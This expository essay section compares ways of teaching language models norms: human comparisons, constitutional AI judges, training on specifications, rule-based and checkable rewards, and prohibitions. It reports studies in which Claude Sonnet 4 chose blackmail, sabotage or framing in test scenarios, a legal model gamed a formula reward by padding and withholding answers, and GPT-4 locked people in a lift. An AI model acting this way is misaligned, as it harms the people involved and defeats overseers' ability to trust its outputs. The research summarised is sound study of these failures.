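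Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart explain this as a "normative bias". Raters reward cooperative, fair and socially appropriate answers, so an aligned model predicts that people will behave as they should. This prediction is often right for simple choices but fails when people bluff, retaliate or hold a grudge. Pretrained models still won about five times as often when both versions received identical prompts, so the prompt format doesn't explain the result. A general loss of ability doesn't explain it either, because aligned models did better on the simple tasks.

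However, the paper uses "normative" to mean both what raters approve of and the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the games played once, the average correlation with the equilibrium was 0.41 for aligned models' predictions and 0.28 for pretrained models', while the correlation for people's choices was 0.62. But the equilibrium of a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma is to betray the other player, whereas raters are supposed to reward cooperation. Aligned models also won on games of that type, by 57 to 14. They may have learned to give textbook answers rather than learned a moral norm, a possibility the researchers also raise.

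The experiment can't show how much of the change came from comparisons, because the aligned models had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. The 120 pairs are not independent, since many belong to the same families and all predicted the same decisions, so the paper's very small p-values overstate the certainty. In the games with several rounds, people were playing against language models, though they didn't know this for certain.

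Someone who accepts a norm against retaliation can still predict that other people will retaliate, because the norm governs only their own conduct. Yet when the researchers explicitly asked for a prediction of what a human would do in bargaining and negotiation, pretrained models still beat post-trained ones in 105 comparisons and lost in 3. Post-training seems to have changed the models' predictions about people as well as their own answers, as one might expect from a method that shifts the probabilities of outputs without specifying when the shift should apply.

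### Norms that change after training

A reward model also records the norms of a particular time. Public attitudes change, laws change, and new technology raises questions that older norms didn't address. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study a case in which the delay affects people as well as the model. Their mathematical model contains a user with values V, an assistant with an estimate M of those values, and an environment in which the most suitable values, E, keep changing. For a single user, at each step,

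change in V = α·(M − V) + w·(E − V)

change in M = λ·(V − M)

Here α is how strongly the assistant influences the user, w is how quickly the user learns from the environment, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate. The paper calls α "alignment strength", but it doesn't measure how well the assistant is aligned in the usual sense.

If E moves at a constant speed v, then V and M eventually move at that speed too. For M to do so, V − M must equal v/λ. Substituting this into the equation for V gives the distance by which the user's values trail the environment:

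E − V = v · (α + λ) / (λ·w)

With the paper's default values, α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the user's values are 40 steps behind the environment. Without the assistant's influence, they would be 20 steps behind. If the assistant updated ten times more slowly, the delay would grow to 220 steps. If it never updated, the user's values would move a third as fast as the environment and keep falling further behind.

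Users might not notice. In the model, they rely on the assistant as long as it agrees with them, and the gap between them and the assistant, v/λ, doesn't depend on α. A user and an assistant can therefore stay close while both fall behind, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. In their simulations, people also took longer to recover from a sudden change in social norms when the influence was stronger.

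These results come from equations and simulations, not from observations of users. They concern personal assistants that keep learning about one person, whereas standard RLHF pools many people's choices and leaves the reward fixed until developers retrain. A fixed reward only loosely resembles the case in which the assistant never updates. The model also assumes that E is the best set of values to hold. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting a social change can sometimes be morally necessary, in which case a delay could do good.

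Sometimes the meaning of a norm changes. Spizzirri's example is transparency. Raters might reward clear explanations of a model's reasoning, and this would seem to cover transparency until models could produce clear explanations that didn't reflect how they had reached their answers. The old labels don't show whether raters wanted clear explanations or faithful ones. Spizzirri doubts that retraining solves the problem, arguing that new labels would still use the old concepts. But once somebody has noticed the distinction, developers can rewrite the guidelines and include clear but unfaithful explanations in new comparisons.

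Old comparisons are hard to reuse after developers change a norm if the labels don't record the raters' reasons. Suppose developers decide that their model has been too reluctant to discuss a certain medical topic. Some raters rejected answers on that topic because they thought the model should avoid it, and others because the answers were wrong. Only the first group's labels are out of date, but developers can't tell which those are. They must discard good evidence, keep training on a norm they have abandoned, or pay people to judge the answers again.

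## Can written principles or checkable rewards supply what comparisons leave out?

If an AI model judges the answers, developers can apply a changed norm by editing the judge's written instructions and having it relabel the old comparisons. This approach began with Anthropic's Constitutional AI in 2022. Other methods train the model on the text of the rules, turn the rules into a formula, or have a program check the result. Each supplies something that human comparisons lack, but most still need a trained model to interpret the rules.

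### AI judges with written principles

Constitutional AI starts from a list of principles, called the constitution. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes its two phases. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful responds to harmful requests. A copy of the model criticises each response using one randomly chosen principle, and the original model revises the response. After several rounds, developers fine-tune a new model on the revisions and some ordinary helpful answers.

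In the second phase, the new model writes pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks the answer in each pair that better fits a randomly drawn principle. These picks replace human comparisons, and training continues as in RLHF.

The principle appears in the judge's prompt but not in the label, so the reward model is trained on which answer won without being given the reason. Drawing principles at random can also turn a balance between them into a nearly strict priority. Suppose three of four principles favour a helpful answer and the fourth favours a cautious one. The judge then picks the helpful answer 75% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1. If the base policy gives the two answers equally often, training at η = 10 raises the policy's odds of giving the helpful one from even to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1, although nobody wrote that helpfulness should almost always win.

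The main advantage of AI feedback is that it makes labels cheaper. Liu, Shi and Sun cite results suggesting that it can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue at a much lower cost. Developers can therefore afford to collect comparisons that an ordinary dataset lacks, such as refusals against full answers, or rude corrections against polite falsehoods. But Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that the reward has the same blind spots as the AI judge and that the trained model can learn to exploit them.

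### How much the wording settles

He et al. tested whether different judges interpret the same principle the same way. They took 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution, written for choosing between two answers, and rephrased them as requirements for a single answer. Five open models judged whether the answers in 1,000 real chatbot conversations met each requirement. For 20 of the 56 requirements, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the cases. For the requirement to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in more than 85% of cases.

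This measure makes disagreement look large because a single dissenter among the five judges counts as disagreement. If each judge independently departed from the usual reading 13% of the time, the five would fail to agree unanimously in half of the cases. The rephrasing may also have increased disagreement, because a judge can pick the less discriminatory of two answers without deciding whether a recipe must "clearly recognize" a right to equality.

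Telling the judges how to interpret the text, for example narrowly or according to its purpose, usually reduced disagreement on the five most disputed requirements. Someone still has to choose the method of interpretation, and judges can agree on a poor reading.

Written principles also expose disagreements between people without resolving them. About 1,000 US adults proposed and voted on principles for a project called Collective Constitutional AI. One proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations. Another was that developers should not train AI on the principles of DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). He and colleagues consider these two proposals incompatible. The project kept statements that won enough support within each opinion group, but some of these still conflict.

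### Training on the text itself

Developers can also train a model on text that gives the reasons for a norm. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic sets out the values it intends its model to have and admits that the model's behaviour may not always match them. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the document to create synthetic training data and rank responses. The current version relies more on reasoning from principles than on rigid rules, but keeps some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons.

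*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares examples of good conduct with examples that also explain it. The tests put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. The researchers generated similar situations, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, and fine-tuned the model on them. The rate fell only to 15%. The result was worse when they used Anthropic's RLHF preference model to choose the transcripts.

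The researchers then added instructions about ethics and openness while generating the transcripts, and deleted the instructions before training. The new transcripts more often discussed why the tempting action was wrong, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%.

In another dataset, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the model advised them, so the model itself faced no such temptations. Claude drafted each dilemma from a section of the constitution, answered it, then rewrote the answer with that section in view. Fine-tuning on these conversations worked at least as well with about a tenth of the text. Without the final rewrite, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

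These experiments support teaching reasons along with conduct, but don't fully isolate the effect of the reasons. The added instructions and the rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways, and the model doing the rewriting had to interpret the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect their methods to stop a model from exploiting flawed rewards later in training, and say developers still need a way to keep rewards consistent with the constitution.

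*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly what text can add. Before fine-tuning their models, the researchers trained them on synthetic documents about a specification, a set of rules like OpenAI's *Model Spec*. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. The fine-tuning examples had left those values open, much as Anna's and Ben's identical labels did their norms.

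OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) trains reasoning models to recall the relevant rules and reason about them before they answer.

### How well models follow their specifications

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations that cover all the text-based parts of the company's *Model Spec*. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, o3 in 80%, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Some of the improvement may come from changes to the specification since OpenAI trained the older models. The prompts were everyday requests rather than attempts to trick the model.

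GPT-5 Thinking did the grading, so its own top score may partly reflect agreement with itself. For each prompt, the grader received the whole specification and a short, human-checked rubric defining compliance for that prompt. Guo and Wolfe write that the specification should be enough in theory, but that the rubrics made the grading more accurate.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an outside audit, tested whether each company's models followed that company's own rules, with one of the company's models as the judge. The share of responses judged to comply was 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. Google's figure is hard to interpret because the rules came from a 2022 project for a different chatbot, Sparrow. The researchers also chose prompts that would produce both good and bad responses, so the percentages don't show how often the models comply in ordinary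 use.

Compliance is harder to judge when principles conflict. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph telling the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50%. Models from three companies judged whether the responses of five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's specification.

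Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time, close to the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's human raters, though the tasks were different. On the requests that divided OpenAI's models most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote of the judges, and 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough. Zhang and colleagues traced many such failures to contradictions and ambiguities in the specification. When even the strongest available judges interpret a text differently, the developer's choice of judge helps determine the norm that the model learns.

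### Rewards built from explicit rules

A rule-based reward breaks a norm into parts and scores each part separately. For example, the version of OpenAI's specification that Ahmed and colleagues tested said that refusals should usually consist of a brief apology and a brief statement that the model can't help, and should never be preachy. A developer could turn this into

reward = w₁ · (brief apology) + w₂ · (brief statement) − w₃ · (preaching)

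where each bracket is 1 if the response has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. Unlike a reward model, the formula shows exactly which features earn reward and how much each one counts. A program can measure length, but deciding whether a refusal is preachy takes a person or a trained judge. Developers may be tempted to keep only the features that are easy to count.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, deliberately did this with legal questions. Their reward was a fixed formula:

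reward = 1.0 · citations + 0.7 · legal jargon + 0.3 · length

They measured each feature in standard deviations from the starting model's average and capped the value at ±3. The formula used no human comparisons, no learned reward model and no check of whether the answer was right. They used this formula to train Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 16 sets of yes-or-no legal questions. During training, the average reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7. The true reward, which was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, stayed near zero.

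The true reward stayed flat even though the model almost stopped answering, which scores no worse than guessing under that reward. Before training, the model answered 90% of the test questions (50% right and 40% wrong), for an average true reward of 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. Afterwards, it answered 11% (7% right and 4% wrong), for an average of about 0.03.

The formula neither rewarded nor penalised a final answer, but responses could be at most 256 tokens long, and the length reward kept growing beyond that limit. The model learned to write up to the limit, so the answer line, which had to come last, was usually cut off. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer. They trained one model once, and it answered only about 35 test questions after training, too few to show whether it could still reason about law.

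The study isn't evidence about human raters, whose choices never entered the reward, or about programs that check correctness.

A small bonus for correctness would not have made short answers competitive. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1, while responses late in training averaged about 1.0, so a correct short answer would have needed a bonus of more than 2.

### Rewards that a program can check

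With a verifiable reward, an output typically scores 1 if it passes the program's check and 0 if it fails. The exponential formula then takes a simple form:

trained odds of passing = base odds of passing × e^η

At η = 10, the ideal policy passes 96% of the time even if the base policy passes only once in a thousand attempts. A unit test gives the same result however agreeable or confident the answer sounds, so this reward avoids the noise and biases of human raters.

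Reaching that ideal policy can be difficult. If the base policy passes once in a thousand attempts, eight answers to the same prompt will all fail 99.2% of the time. GRPO learns from differences between the answers' scores, so it learns nothing when all eight are zero.

Because every passing output gets the same reward, the formula also implies that the ideal policy keeps those outputs in the same relative proportions as the base policy. If nine in ten of the base policy's working programs are hard to read, nine in ten of the ideal policy's will be too. Wang and colleagues point out that when only the final answer is checked, a lucky guess or a correct answer with invented reasoning gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

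A proof checker closes part of this gap, because it verifies every step of a formal proof. But someone has to translate the original question into formal language, and the checker can't verify that the translation means what the person intended. Wen and colleagues' experiment, which rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, showed that software tests have a similar limit. Even a perfect check of correctness wouldn't prevent a model from becoming reward-seeking.

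### Are prohibitions easier to learn?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that developers should focus on what people reject. Whether one answer is better than another depends on context and on many qualities at once, but Cheng considers prohibitions separate, finite and possible to check one by one. Each new prohibition shrinks the set of permitted answers, so with enough of them, almost any remaining answer should be acceptable.

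In the Great Wall example, a perfectly enforced ban on endorsing false beliefs would remove the agreeing answer, however much raters liked it. If the remaining answers kept their relative probabilities, the model would correct the user 86% of the time and evade the point 14% of the time. A ban can also reject both answers in a pair.

But the model can satisfy the ban equally well by correcting the user or by evading the point. An empty answer would satisfy this ban and many others, so adding prohibitions does not ensure that the answers still allowed are useful. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may still need positive preferences.

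The paper reports no new experiments, and the studies it cites give limited support. In one, a method that only penalised wrong answers matched standard reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The method relied on the model's existing ability to find right answers. A program can also check these answers, so the result may be due more to reliable checking than to penalties. Another method, KTO, learns from both desirable and undesirable answers.

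Cheng's main example is Constitutional AI, and Cheng describes its principles as mostly negative. But one of the original principles asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would more likely give. The judge also still picks the better of two answers. Cheng credits the method with making Claude less sycophantic and cites Sharma and colleagues, but they found sycophancy in Claude 2 as well.

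Prohibitions need interpretation too. OpenAI's specification told models to avoid advice that could cause immediate physical harm if improper. In Ahmed and colleagues' audit, judges marked responses explaining how to perform CPR as violations of this rule, although CPR can save a life. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4 controlled an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human or allow one to come to harm. GPT-4 locked a couple inside to protect them from a virus outbreak.

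Even the prohibition "do not fabricate citations", one of Cheng's examples, works only if the check can detect fabrication. Sahoo and Shenk extracted 12 case names from their trained model's responses, and all passed a test of whether they looked like real citations. Only a search of a case database could show whether the cases existed. With such a database, this prohibition would be easy to enforce, whereas a ban on "harm" would still depend on someone's judgement. The advantage Cheng attributes to prohibitions therefore seems to come mostly from how easily violations can be checked.

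### Methods and gaps

| Method | Gap it narrows | Gap it leaves | Where judgement remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges with written principles | Missing comparisons; labels that are costly to update | Labels still omit reasons; the judge's errors enter the reward | Interpreting each principle and picking the better answer |
| Training on a specification | Missing reasons; behaviour in unfamiliar situations | Later rewards may conflict with the text | Writing and selecting examples that fit the text |
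| Rewards built from explicit rules | Hidden reasons for a score | Qualities that no rule measures | Choosing features and weights; scoring features that a program can't count |
| Program or proof checker | Rater noise; flattery; persuasive errors | Qualities beyond the check; rare successes | Writing the tests or the formal statement |
| Prohibitions | No fixed line between acceptable and unacceptable answers | No guidance on which permitted answer is best | Deciding what counts as a violation |
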